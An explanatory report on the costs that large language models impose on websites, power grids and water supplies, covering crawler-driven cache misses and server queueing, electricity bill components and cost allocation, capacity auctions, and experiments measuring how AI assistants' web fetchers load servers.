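# The costs large language models impose on websites, power grids and water supplies

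## The costs, who bears them, and how web pages and electricity are paid for

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models by using computers to process enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the public web, and adjust each model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then serve the finished models, which means running them every time someone types a question.

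Training and running large language models put load on infrastructure that other people own or share. AI companies send programs to request pages from websites, to gather text and to look things up for users, and the site owners pay for the servers that handle these requests. The models run in data centres, large buildings full of computers that draw power from the same grid as the households around them. Neither the site owners nor the households choose how many pages the companies collect or where the data centres go. Whether they end up paying for those choices depends on how web hosts and electricity suppliers charge.

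### Externalities and price effects

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. In an example from CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, noisy students in the street late at night disturb residents' sleep and bear none of that cost. Shifting costs onto others is unfair and leads to waste. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains the waste with a polluting factory whose owner weighs only the factory's own costs. Because the cost to society is higher, the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to pay for the harm. Similarly, a company that pays nothing for the load it puts on a website has little reason to request fewer pages.

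A price effect, which economists also call a pecuniary externality, works through the market price. If a large employer opens in a town and its well-paid staff bid up rents, existing tenants pay more for the same flats. Much of their loss is a transfer to landlords, not a waste of resources. When data centres raise the demand for electricity, every buyer on that market also pays a higher price, and the owners of power plants collect the increase.

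A price effect can still do real damage. Lee and Schmalz (2026), in *Data Centers and Electricity Bills*, model a town with a fixed supply of electricity in which a new data centre drives up the price. Households that can borrow freely spread the higher bill over time and lose nothing overall, because in the model the extra revenue eventually comes back to them. Households at their borrowing limit have to cut other spending. House prices then fall, which reduces how much people can borrow against their homes, so they cut spending again. Much of this depends on the assumption that the revenue comes back. If it goes to shareholders elsewhere, the households are poorer, even if the economy as a whole has lost nothing.

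### Three reasons to request a page

A crawler is a program that automatically requests web pages and stores them. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker sort AI crawling into three categories by purpose. Training crawlers collect pages that a company uses to train a model. Search crawlers build an index, a database of pages that an AI service consults later to answer questions. The third category, which they call "agent", covers programs that act for a person in real time. The most common kind is the user-triggered fetcher, which requests a page when someone asks an AI assistant a question.

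OpenAI fetches web pages with separate programs for training (GPTBot), search (OAI-SearchBot) and users' questions (ChatGPT-User). The purpose matters to the site because a training crawl, unlike a fetch for a waiting user, can be put off until a quiet hour. However, if a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search. Lee and Becker list Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot among the crawlers that combine the two.

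A site owner can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which pages automated visitors may request. The convention dates from 1994, and *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, made it a formal internet specification. Obeying the file is voluntary. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and OpenAI warns that they may not apply to its ChatGPT-User agent, because a person triggers each visit.

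Lee and Becker write that for thirty years search engines copied pages and sent readers back in return. They argue that AI companies have broken this bargain by taking pages and returning nothing. Both work for Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers and charging them, so the company has a commercial interest in that account. Still, the bargain explains why many site owners want to block training crawlers but allow search crawlers.

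### What one page request costs the site owner

When a reader clicks a link to an article, on many sites the request goes first to a content delivery network (CDN) rather than straight to the site owner's server. A CDN is a company's worldwide set of caches, which store recently requested pages. Cloudflare runs one of the largest. If the nearest cache has a valid copy of the article, the reader gets it immediately. Engineers call this a hit.

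If the cache holds no copy of the page, the request is a miss and goes to the origin server, the site owner's machine, which looks the page up or builds it from a database. The page returns to the reader through the cache, which keeps a copy until the copy expires or other pages push it out. Wildani and Ahmad, in *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, compare a miss to a local library having to order a book from another library, so that the reader gets it later.

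A cache hit uses bandwidth, the volume of data delivered. The website's owner may pay the CDN for it by volume or through a flat subscription. A cache miss also uses bandwidth between the CDN and the origin server, as well as the origin server's processor and database. An owner without a CDN or their own cache bears the full cost of every request.

Much of this cost does not show up as a bill straight away. A small site often rents one server at a fixed monthly price, so extra requests cost nothing until the server is full. After that, pages load slowly for everybody or the site goes down, and the owner must either accept this or rent a bigger machine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that runs busy sites itself, names higher hosting costs, slower pages and outages as the harms of careless crawling, and expects some sites to close if it continues.

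Websites also pay for the staff time needed to notice a surge in traffic, work out which visitors are causing it and block them without shutting out readers. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, report "constant disruption" for the engineers who keep the sites running at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia.

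Crawlers cause more cache misses than people do. Readers mostly request the same popular articles, which a cache can serve with few resources, while a crawler copying the whole site also requests pages that nobody has opened in months. The Wikimedia Foundation has two main data centres and five that only cache. Petrillo and Müller explain in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that caches frequently handle requests from humans, while requests from bots are more likely to reach a main data centre. Request counts therefore understate the load from a crawler, by an amount that depends on how the cache behaves.

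### How an electricity bill is built up

Electricity suppliers charge for energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity customers use over time, measured in megawatt-hours; one megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours, the unit on household bills. Capacity is the power a system can supply at one moment, measured in megawatts. A data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, and the grid must also have 100 megawatts available for it when demand peaks.

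The clearest published breakdown of these costs comes from PJM, which operates the largest US electricity market, covering 13 states and Washington, D.C. The averages in the last column below are from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent watchdog.

| Part of the bill | What it pays for | What sets the price | PJM average per megawatt-hour, January–July 2026 |
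|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Producing the electricity | Wholesale market | $75.47 |
| Capacity | Power plants' commitment to be available | Capacity auction | $19.34 |
| Transmission | High-voltage lines over long distances | Regulated rates | $19.38 |
| Distribution | Local lines to homes and businesses | State-regulated rates | Not a wholesale cost |

Smaller items added about $2, bringing the wholesale total to $116.53 per megawatt-hour. A household that used 900 kilowatt-hours in a month and paid these average rates would owe about $105 before distribution charges, including $68 for energy and $17 each for capacity and transmission. The proportions vary with the weather. Capacity made up 8% of the wholesale cost in January 2026, when a winter storm raised energy prices, and 25% in March.

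In the energy market, the operator accepts power plants' offers from the cheapest upwards until supply meets demand, and all the accepted plants receive the price of the last one needed. Additional demand forces the operator to call on a more expensive plant, and everyone pays that plant's price. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) agree in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, comparing this to house prices when demand exceeds supply, but add that such effects often fade as new supply arrives. Their concession that demand raises prices carries some weight because the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for their work.

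In a capacity auction, held separately from the sale of electricity, the grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available in a future year. It buys enough capacity to cover the forecast peak plus a safety margin. In June 2025 the standard supply rate in Chicago rose by 3 cents to about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the local utility gave the previous year's capacity auction as the main cause. The Regulatory Assistance Project (RAP), which works on energy regulation, estimates that the increase costs most homes roughly $100 to $200 a year. RAP sees clear signs that data-centre growth contributes to such increases, but it also blames slow permits, long queues to connect new plants, and hurried changes to the auction rules.

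Large data centres connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines and, as RAP notes, rarely affect the cost of local distribution wires. The Electricity Forum's *U.S. Electricity and natural gas prices explained*, an undated trade page, repeats a national breakdown of electricity bills from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency: 56% for generation, 31% for distribution and 13% for transmission. According to EIA, utilities' spending on distribution has overtaken their spending on transmission and on production. Bills can therefore rise considerably for reasons that have little to do with data centres.

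### How regulators divide the costs

A data centre's costs can reach its neighbours through wholesale market prices. Utilities also spread the cost of new infrastructure over all ratepayers, according to Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative (cited in Fortune, 2026). Ratepayers are customers whose regulated electricity or water rates recover the supplier's costs.

State regulators decide how much of those costs each group of customers pays, and Beer and colleagues describe the procedure. The utility first adds up everything it may recover from customers in a year, including an approved profit on its investments. Analysts sort that total by function, such as transmission or distribution, and then by whether each cost depends on the energy customers use, their demand at busy times, or the number of customers. Each class of customer (residential, commercial, industrial, agricultural)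 then pays a share of each cost equal to its share of that energy, demand or customer count. If households account for 40% of demand in the peak hour, they pay 40% of the costs that peak demand causes. In states where utilities buy their power on a wholesale market, the regulator mainly divides the costs of the wires, and the cost of generation passes through to customers.

US households paid an average of 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and industrial customers paid 8.62 cents, according to EIA's *Factors affecting electricity prices*. Large customers take power at high voltage and cost less to serve, so the gap does not prove that households subsidise industry. A subsidy, or cost shift, arises when one group pays more than the costs it causes. That can happen if a utility builds lines for a data centre and the regulator keeps dividing costs by the shares set before the data centre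 arrived. But a large new customer may lower the average rate if it brings in more money than it costs to serve.

Many utilities now offer large-load tariffs, which are special rates and contracts meant to make very big electricity customers pay the costs they cause. A typical tariff requires the customer to pay for 70% to 90% of its contracted capacity even if it uses less, or to pay up front for its own substation. This gives other customers some protection if a data centre closes early or never reaches its planned size.

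### Why data centres need water

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and many data centres get rid of that heat by evaporating water. Many of the power plants that supply these centres also need cooling water.

Water use is reported as either withdrawal or consumption, and the two figures can differ widely. Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a source, and consumption is the part that evaporates or otherwise does not return to it.

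### Bots, data centres and language models

Almost nobody measures the costs of language models directly. A web server's log records a visiting program's network address and the name the program gives, which may be false. Petrillo and Müller write, "Anyone can pretend to be 'AIbot'", and EFF describes crawlers that use misleading names or spread their requests over many addresses. Site operators who attribute a surge in traffic to AI companies are often inferring this from the timing and pattern of requests.

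Broad counts of bots include much more than language model crawlers. Wildani and Ahmad put automated traffic at 32% of everything that crosses Cloudflare's network, a figure that includes search engines, advertising systems and programs that check whether a site is still up. Even among requests from identified AI crawlers, *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026), drawing on Cloudflare's data, classes 39% as mixed-purpose. At Wikimedia, Mueller and colleagues attribute most of the growth in requests to bots that collect training data "for large language models (LLMs) and other use cases", and much of the added bandwidth was used for images, which train picture generators as well as language models. The cost an operator measures for all bots is at best an upper limit on the part that language models cause, and the true cost could exceed it because crawlers that pass for human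 readers aren't counted.

Electricity meters also don't separate language models from other computing. They register the power that a whole building draws, whether its computers are running a chatbot, streaming films or storing a bank's records. Monitoring Analytics includes all of that load when it calculates how much data centres add to the cost of wholesale power. Capacity prices also depend on forecasts, so households may already be paying for data centres that have not been built. Language models' share of data centres' total electricity use can understate their effect on prices, because additional demand pushes prices up and AI may account for much more of the recent growth than of the total.

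## Theory: when one user's load raises another's costs

On a website or a power grid, a small amount of extra use can greatly raise other people's costs, or it can lower costs for everyone. Simple arithmetic shows which outcome to expect. The website, utility and power markets in the worked examples are imaginary, and their figures are illustrative.

### Cache misses and the origin server

The load on a site's origin server depends on the number of requests and on the hit rate, which is the share of requests that the cache answers:

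origin load = requests × (1 − hit rate)

Suppose readers send a news site one million requests a day and the cache serves 95% of them. The other 50,000 go to the origin server. A crawler then adds 250,000 requests a day, and the cache serves only 30% of these, so 175,000 more reach the origin. Traffic has grown by 25%, but the origin server now handles 225,000 requests a day, 4.5 times as many as before.

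The jump is so large because a crawler's request is 14 times as likely as a reader's to miss the cache (70% against 5%). If the crawler's hit rate were also 95%, the origin's load would rise by only 25%. The jump would also be smaller if the cache served readers less well. If only 80% of readers' requests hit the cache, the origin would already handle 200,000 requests a day, and the same crawler would not quite double that. Well-cached sites therefore see the largest proportional increases, and their owners have had the least reason to pay for a powerful server.

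The crawler's low hit rate in this example is plausible because crawlers rarely request the same page twice. Wildani and Ahmad cite figures showing that over 90% of the pages in Common Crawl, a monthly copy of a large part of the web, have unique content. They also modelled an AI assistant that searches repeatedly to improve an answer, and typically 70% to 100% of what it fetched in each round was new.

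A crawler can also make readers' requests miss the cache. When Cloudflare's caches are full, they drop whichever page has gone longest without a request. A crawler working through an old archive makes each rarely read page the most recently requested one, so the cache drops pages that readers requested an hour ago.

Suppose this lowers the readers' hit rate from 95% to 93%. Their requests then put 70,000 a day on the origin instead of 50,000, and the total rises to 245,000, 4.9 times the original load. The extra 20,000 misses appear in the site's logs as ordinary visits by people, so an owner who counts only the crawler's requests will overlook them. Measuring them requires comparing the same cache with and without crawlers, as Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) did in *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era*, using a prototype modelled on Wikimedia's system.

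### Why readers notice a busy server

Pages slow down well before a server is completely full. In the simplest model of a queue, a single server deals with requests one at a time, and they arrive at random and take varying amounts of work. The average time from a request's arrival to its completion is then:

time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

A server that can handle 100 requests a second takes 10 milliseconds to answer an average request when no others are waiting. At 50 requests a second, the average time, including the wait, is 20 milliseconds. At 90 it is 100 milliseconds, and at 98 it is 500 milliseconds. At 100 or more, the queue keeps growing until visitors give up or the server turns them away.

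If this server is the news site's origin and was 20% busy before the crawler arrived, requests took 12.5 milliseconds. At 4.5 times the load, the server is 90% busy and requests take 100 milliseconds. The two-point drop in the readers' hit rate, which looked minor in the cache calculation, raises the load to 4.9 times its original level. The server is then 98% busy and requests take 500 milliseconds. If the server had been more than about 22% busy at the start, it could not have kept up with even the 4.5-fold load.

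Readers whose pages come from the cache don't notice the delay. It affects people who open less popular pages, search the site or log in, because a cache usually can't serve those requests.

The owner can buy a faster server, and the hosting bill need not rise 4.5 times just because the load did. To get back to 12.5 milliseconds while handling 90 requests a second, the site needs a server that can process 170 a second, 1.7 times the original speed. An increase in load is therefore a poor guide to the increase in hosting costs, at least for a site that had spare capacity.

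Queueing theory also has an exact measure of the cost that one request imposes on others. Jacobovic and Mandjes (2022), in *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes*, define it as the total waiting time that everyone else would save if one customer gave up being served. They start from a formula for its average that Haviv and Ritov derived in 1998. For the simple queue above it reduces to:

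delay to others = utilisation / (1 − utilisation)², measured in average service times

At 50% utilisation, one more request delays other visitors by a total of 2 service times, and at 90% it delays them by 90. On the example server, these delays are 20 milliseconds and 0.9 seconds. The crawler's own request takes only 0.1 seconds at 90% utilisation, which is easily tolerable for a program collecting training data. Its operator therefore has little reason to hold back, even when the combined delay to others is nine times the crawler's own.

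Heavy requests delay others disproportionately. By the same formula, at 90% utilisation, a request that needs ten times the average work delays others almost 15 times as much as an average request does. Two crawlers that send the same number of requests can therefore cause very different delays if one requests pages that are slow to build.

Real servers work on many requests at once, which reduces the effect. However, Wildani and Ahmad observe that AI bots often send requests in parallel, and such bursts create longer queues than random arrivals do. The formula shows that delays rise steeply as a server nears capacity, but it can't predict the delay at a particular site. That would require the hit rates of readers and crawlers, the readers' hit rate without crawling, and how busy the origin was beforehand, none of which can be learned from a count of crawler requests alone.

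### Average cost and the cost of one more customer

Crawler operators pay nothing towards the servers their crawlers use, but data centre operators pay for their electricity, so a new data centre can lower other customers' bills as well as raise them.

Consider a utility that spends $1 billion a year on fixed costs, such as power plants, wires and staff. It sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (10 terawatt-hours) a year, and each kilowatt-hour costs it another 4 cents, mainly for fuel. Its total cost is $1.4 billion a year, or 14 cents per kilowatt-hour.

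A data centre then asks for 2 terawatt-hours a year. Its effect on the average cost depends on the incremental cost, which is everything the utility spends because of the new customer, including any new plants and lines. If the utility has spare capacity, the incremental cost might be 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the average falls to 12.7 cents. If the utility has to build at high prices, the incremental cost might be 18 cents, and the average rises to 14.7 cents. The average falls whenever the incremental cost is below the old average.

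How the gain or loss divides between the data centre and everyone else depends on the data centre's own rate. Suppose it has negotiated 8 cents:

| | Incremental cost of 6 cents | Incremental cost of 18 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's total cost | $1.52 billion | $1.76 billion |
| Average cost per kilowatt-hour | 12.7 cents | 14.7 cents |
| Data centre's payment | $160 million | $160 million |
| Remaining cost for other customers | $1.36 billion | $1.60 billion |
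| Other customers' rate (14 cents before) | 13.6 cents | 16.0 cents |
| Change in other customers' yearly bills | $40 million less | $200 million more |

A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month saves $3.60 in the first case and pays $18 more in the second.

In the first case, the data centre's rate of 8 cents is well below the average but is not a subsidy, because it covers the 6 cents it costs to serve the data centre. At a rate of 5 cents, other customers would pay $20 million more a year, even though the average cost across all customers would still fall to 12.7 cents. A fall in a state's average rates as data centres arrive therefore does not prove that households gained. In the second case, a rate of 20 cents would leave other customers $40 million better off despite the expensive new plants. ESIG's *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates*, a primer that consultants at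 the Brattle Group wrote for an association of grid specialists, gives the general rule that other customers' rates tend to fall when the revenue from a new customer exceeds the incremental cost of serving it.

A stylised graph in EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026) shows average cost falling at first as demand grows, then rising once the system needs expensive additions. EPRI, a research institute funded mostly by electricity companies, points out that data centres use power more steadily than most customers. Average demand on the US grid is about 55% of peak demand, while planners usually assume 70% to 90% for a data centre. A power plant running at 85% of its capacity produces about 50% more electricity than one running at 55%, for the same fixed cost. But if the system has no spare capacity, steady demand may require new plants, and this advantage can disappear.

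EPRI also argues that the right comparison is with future average costs. Many utilities are replacing old plants anyway, and a new customer can share that expense. This is a fair point, and it makes the effect on bills harder to measure, because nobody can observe what they would have been without the data centre.

Utilities also run a risk because they have to build on forecasts. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, estimate that a large data centre often takes 12 to 24 months to bring online, while new plants and transmission lines take three to seven years. Suppose that, of the 6 cents in the cheap case, 2 cents pay for new equipment, or $40 million a year, and that the data centre uses only half the power it asked for. It pays $80 million. The utility spends $40 million on running costs and still owes $40 million for the equipment,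 so the other customers gain nothing. If the data centre uses even less, they make up the difference. Xie and colleagues explain that regulators traditionally don't keep separate accounts for new and old equipment within a class of customers, so the cost of an underused line spreads to customers who never needed it.

### The condition for lower rates

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, derive a more exact condition from a model in which a planner meets demand at the lowest cost and customers' payments just cover that cost. While the system has spare capacity, new demand lowers the average price if that price is higher than the running cost of the next kilowatt-hour. The average price is higher almost everywhere because retail rates include many fixed costs. They calculate that when running costs are about half the average price, 10% more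 demand should lower that price by about 5%.

If the system has no spare capacity, the condition is stricter. With all costs per kilowatt-hour, it becomes:

average price > running cost + (1 + safety margin) × (cost of new capacity − running costs it saves)

The last term accounts for the fuel a new plant saves, since it is often more efficient than the old ones. Watten and colleagues illustrate the condition with a wholesale price of about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour and a national average retail rate of 12 cents, both from 2014 to 2016. A new gas plant typically has a fixed cost of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. They raise that by 60% for the recent equipment shortage and add a 15% safety margin, which gives just under 4 cents. The wholesale price and the fixed cost add up to less than 8 cents, which is below the retail rate, so the average price should fall.

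Prices have risen since then. At PJM's 2026 energy price of about 7.5 cents, the total is about 11 cents, excluding the cost of any new lines. Retail rates have risen too, so the condition may still hold in PJM, but by a smaller margin than the older figures suggest.

The condition depends on companies being able to build new capacity freely, and it applies to small, lasting changes in demand on a system that was already running at the lowest cost. In a competitive market, free entry leads to the outcome a planner would choose, because any rise in prices attracts new plants until the price returns to the cost of building one. Watten and colleagues estimate that data centres lowered average household rates modestly between 2015 and 2024, but they warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers, import tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal permits could reverse the effect.

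In PJM the assumption already looks doubtful. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Oxenham and Youchak, 2026), published by the state of New Jersey, cites PJM's forecast that its peak summer demand will grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030 (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). The study concludes that obstacles outside the market prevent new supply from arriving fast enough. Investors also hesitate because they can't tell how much data-centre demand will materialise, or how PJM will change its auction rules.

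Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, give another reason why investors might build too little, even without such obstacles. They model a market based on Texas figures, in which data centres' demand starts at 8 gigawatts and grows by 6 gigawatts a year. With no new supply, the wholesale price doubles in about ten years, from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour. When an investor can choose how quickly to build, the price still reaches $46 to $49 after six years. Each new plant lowers the price the investor gets for all its other power, so building more eventually stops being worthwhile, even though demand is still growing.

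That result depends heavily on Crosier and colleagues' assumption that a single owner collects the revenue from every plant in the market. A newcomer with no existing plants would not care about lowering the price for the others, so competition should weaken the effect. But Crosier and colleagues also report waits of five to seven years for new gas turbines, long enough for prices to stay high whoever owns the existing plants.

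### One price for every buyer

While supply is tight, one user's added load raises the wholesale price for all buyers, because everyone pays the price of the last plant the operator needs. Suppose existing customers use 10,000 megawatts in a certain hour and the last plant called on charges $40 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre adds 200 megawatts and the next plant charges $60, a 2% rise in demand raises the price by 50%.

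Existing customers pay $200,000 more for that hour. The data centre pays $12,000, which is also what the extra plant charges to run. If the plant's offer matches its actual costs, the data centre has paid for all the additional resources it used. The $200,000 goes to the owners of plants that produce the same output as before at the same cost. It is a transfer caused by a change in price, which economists distinguish from a true externality.

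For cases where demand grows too fast for supply to keep up, Watten and colleagues likewise separate the real cost of new supply from the extra profit existing plants earn. Customers whose suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts avoid much of the price increase. If contracts covered 80% of the existing customers' power in the example, their extra cost would be $40,000 instead of $200,000.

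Capacity auctions can magnify the effect of a small shortage even more. The grid operator uses the forecast peak to draw up a demand curve, a schedule of how much it will pay for each level of capacity. Xie and colleagues explain that when supply is tight, the auction settles on the steep part of this curve, where a small change in quantity moves the price a lot. Suppose 100 gigawatts of plants are on offer and the price rises by $60 per megawatt per day for each gigawatt of shortfall. If the forecast goes up by one gigawatt and no new plant can be ready in time, the higher price applies to all 100 gigawatts. Customers then pay about $2.2 billion more over a year for a 1% increase in forecast demand.

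In that year the payment buys no additional power plants. The harm from the extra demand is a thinner safety margin and a higher risk of blackouts. The high price is useful if it leads companies to build, because some of the money then pays for new plants and the price falls again. If building is slow, the transfer to suppliers continues for years. Utility Dive describes the PJM market monitor's estimate of the capacity costs added by data centres as "revenue to suppliers".

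When the price of electricity rises, some people and businesses use less, and the value of what they give up is a real loss rather than a transfer. Crosier and colleagues assume that ordinary demand would disappear at a wholesale price of $70 per megawatt-hour, while data centres would keep buying up to $150, so in their model, with supply fixed, data centres gradually crowd out other customers. But PJM's average energy price passed $70 in 2026, and ordinary customers there did not stop buying. Households probably give up less electricity than in this model and pay more for what they use, which makes the transfer larger and the real loss smaller.

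An estimate for an actual market needs several quantities that theory can't provide: the cost of new plants and lines, how soon they can be ready, the rate that data centres pay, and how much of other customers' power is bought at the market price. Zhou, Xia and colleagues had to assume some of these in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026), which simulates Texas in 2030 with 371 announced data-centre projects. In their main case, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, 68% of it through wholesale prices and 32% through transmission charges. If companies can build gas plants next to the data centres, the increase is 0.92 cents. The 68% doesn't measure the transfer, because wholesale prices also pay for the fuel and construction of new plants. The simulation also doesn't separate language models from other computing,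 so their share of the increase depends on their share of the new demand.

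## Controlled tests of crawlers and web caches

In a laboratory, researchers can replay a day's traffic without the crawlers, which site owners can't do. They can also set up their own web server, ask an AI assistant about one of its pages, and count the requests that arrive.

### How a scan empties a cache

Zhang and colleagues built their Wikimedia-style prototype on Varnish, an open-source caching program, and mixed simulated AI requests into its traffic. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cache miss rate doubled when AI traffic reached 25% of requests and tripled at 100%.

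When all requests came from AI, the miss rate was three times that of human readers alone. If the two kinds of traffic had not affected each other's miss rates, a mixture with 25% AI requests would have had 1.5 times the original miss rate. The measured rate was twice the original, so some requests missed only because the two kinds of traffic shared a cache. The origin server's load grows faster than the miss rate because AI requests add to the readers' requests. If AI requests make up a quarter of the new total and the miss rate doubles, the origin handles about 2.7 times as many requests as before.

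Crawlers disturb a cache because, when full, it drops whichever page has gone longest without a request, a rule called "least recently used" (LRU). Suppose a cache has room for 1,000 pages and readers open a certain recipe every ten minutes. The recipe stays in the cache only if visitors request fewer than 1,000 other pages in the meantime. If readers request 700 and a crawler adds 600 by taking one new page per second, the cache drops the recipe each time before the next reader opens it. The crawled pages that displaced it were requested once each and may not be requested again for months.

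*Performance and Cost-Aware Cache Provisioning* (2026) describes two newer rules, SIEVE and S3-FIFO, that give a page little protection until it is requested a second time. SIEVE keeps pages in order of arrival and sets a one-bit mark on any page that someone requests again. To make room, it works through the queue from older pages to newer ones, clears the marks it passes and drops the first page without one. The recipe regularly gets a new mark and stays, while the crawler's pages are dropped as soon as SIEVE reaches them.

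S3-FIFO (FIFO stands for "first in, first out") divides the cache into a small trial queue and a larger main queue. New pages enter the trial queue and drop out at its end if nobody has requested them again. The cache also lists the pages it recently dropped, without keeping their contents, and a page on that list goes straight into the main queue when it is next requested. A crawler's scan passes through the trial queue and leaves the main queue mostly unchanged.

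Wildani and Ahmad, whose team at Cloudflare worked with Zhang's, report from initial experiments that either rule could give human readers the same hit rate with or without AI traffic. On a single machine in Cloudflare's network, which uses LRU, the hit rate dropped clearly when they included the AI crawlers they could identify, but they described the impact as "still relatively limited".

Even a perfect rule would leave most of the origin's extra load in place. In the news-site example from the theory section, the origin received 195,000 additional requests a day, and 175,000 of them were the crawler's own misses. Protecting the readers' pages would have removed only the other 20,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore also propose treating AI traffic separately. Wildani and Ahmad suggest serving training crawls from slower storage near the origin, or queuing them while the site is busy.

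### A harder test of the same rules

Kim, Seo and Jeong (2026), in *Beyond Bot Labels*, found a smaller benefit from the newer rules. They took 12.7 million requests that a Polish online shop had logged between November 2019 and May 2020 and replayed them through a simulated cache that could hold 1% of the shop's pages. They then added 2.5 million requests from three kinds of artificial bot. One scanned unpopular pages, one did the same under the name of an ordinary browser, and one repeatedly checked a small set of unpopular pages.

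With the bots present, the cache hit rate for shoppers' requests fell by 4.26 percentage points under LRU, 3.48 under SIEVE and 3.54 under S3-FIFO, so the two newer eviction rules prevented less than a fifth of the loss. About 87% of shoppers' requests hit the cache without the bots, so a fall of four points means roughly a third more misses.

The repetitive bot may explain part of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues. SIEVE and S3-FIFO use a second request as a sign that a page is popular, so they keep the pages this bot requests repeatedly. Cache size also matters. In a smaller trial with two of the bots, the loss was 1.14 points when the cache held 1% of pages and 0.65 points when it held 5%.

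Kim, Seo and Jeong designed their bots as a stress test. Only 1% of the crawlers in a second shop's log sent requests as quickly. The simulation also stored replies that an ordinary web cache would not, and its copies never expired. It used no language model, and the shop's log predates ChatGPT. The result shows that the newer rules can fail against certain patterns of requests, but not that AI crawlers produce those patterns.

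Kim, Seo and Jeong also examined the shop's real traffic, without the artificial bots, and traced each shopper's avoidable miss to the visit that had pushed the page out of the cache. One per cent of visits caused 49% of these misses. About half of that 49% came from visits whose software did not identify itself as a bot, so blocking bots by name would not have stopped them.

In a simulation that sent declared bots past the cache to the origin server, shoppers' hit rate rose by 1.12 percentage points, but the origin had to send out 11.5% more data. With a cache five times as large, the same measure lowered shoppers' hit rate by 0.27 points, probably because the bots had been filling the cache with pages that shoppers later opened.

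### What AI assistants' fetchers do to a server

Chen and colleagues ran two web servers between September and November 2026, one behind Cloudflare with caching switched off and one connected directly to the internet. They gave each AI service a web address and a question about the page there. Every page contained codes that no model could guess, so a correct answer proved that the service had read the page. A tag in the address linked each request in the server's log to the service that had sent it, whatever name the program gave. All the traffic they analysed therefore came from language model products, which is rare in studies of bots.

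The main tests covered the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes the Grok assistant. Google's tool often failed to read the test pages, so Chen and colleagues report its results separately. The table shows how many requests reached the server for one question.

| What the server returned | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal page (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
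| "Not found" | 1 | 1 | 4–7 |
| An internal error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| "Unavailable, try again in ten seconds" | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7 |
| An endless chain of redirects | 2 | 10 | 57–77 |

An overloaded server can include a Retry-After instruction in its reply, which tells the visitor how many seconds to wait before trying again. No service waited the ten seconds specified and then tried again. Anthropic's fetcher sent one request and stopped, which reduces the load on a struggling server. OpenAI's retried before the ten seconds were up when the server replied that it was unavailable, but not when it replied that it had received too many requests. xAI's sent its usual batch of simultaneous requests. Extra requests delay other visitors most when a server is already overloaded.

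The owner of a real site would struggle to recognise xAI's requests. The 8,286 requests carried the names of ordinary browsers and came from 7,774 addresses. Chen and colleagues looked up a random 100 of these addresses by hand and found that 62 belonged to internet or phone providers, whose users one would expect to be people. In a normal log, the six requests from one question to Grok would look like six readers. If they were all for the same page, they could also make it look popular enough to keep in a cache that uses SIEVE or S3-FIFO.

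The fetchers also wasted bandwidth. A program that already has a copy of a page can ask the server whether the page has changed, and if it hasn't, the server sends only a short reply. All three fetchers instead requested the whole page every time they returned. xAI's fetcher downloaded pages in full but used only the first half megabyte, so six requests for a 2-megabyte page would transfer 12 megabytes for an answer based on half a megabyte. OpenAI's fetcher downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files and then rejected them as unsupported. None of the services requested the separate script file that a test page linked to, which a reader's browser would have downloaded, so in that respect a fetch puts less load on a site than a person's visit.

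Only Anthropic's fetcher was seen requesting robots.txt. It kept its copy for about an hour, so a new ban may take that long to have an effect. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file. Chen and colleagues traced no such request to xAI either, but its fetcher identified itself as a browser, which would have hidden one. They conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. However, both test sites allowed every visitor to request every page, so the tests did not directly check whether a fetcher would obey a ban. The conclusion is likely for OpenAI, which warns that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, but the evidence about xAI is weaker.

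### One fetch for many users

The same experiment found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse pages fetched for one customer to answer another, which lowers the load on websites. Chen and colleagues had one customer ask about a page and then a second customer ask for a different code on it. If the second answer was correct and no new request had reached the server, the service must have reused the page. All three companies' services did this in every completed trial, even when the customers used different models or asked from different countries.

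OpenAI's service kept a page for about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's kept pages for a day or more. Suppose 1,000 people ask each service about the same news article, spread evenly over 24 hours. If the services fetched the page again for each person, the site would receive 1,000 requests from OpenAI and 6,000 from xAI. If each service reused one shared copy, OpenAI would send about 48 requests by renewing it every half hour, and xAI perhaps 6 or 12 by renewing it once a day. Reuse can therefore affect a site's load far more than the number of requests per question, the measure by which xAI looks like the heaviest user.

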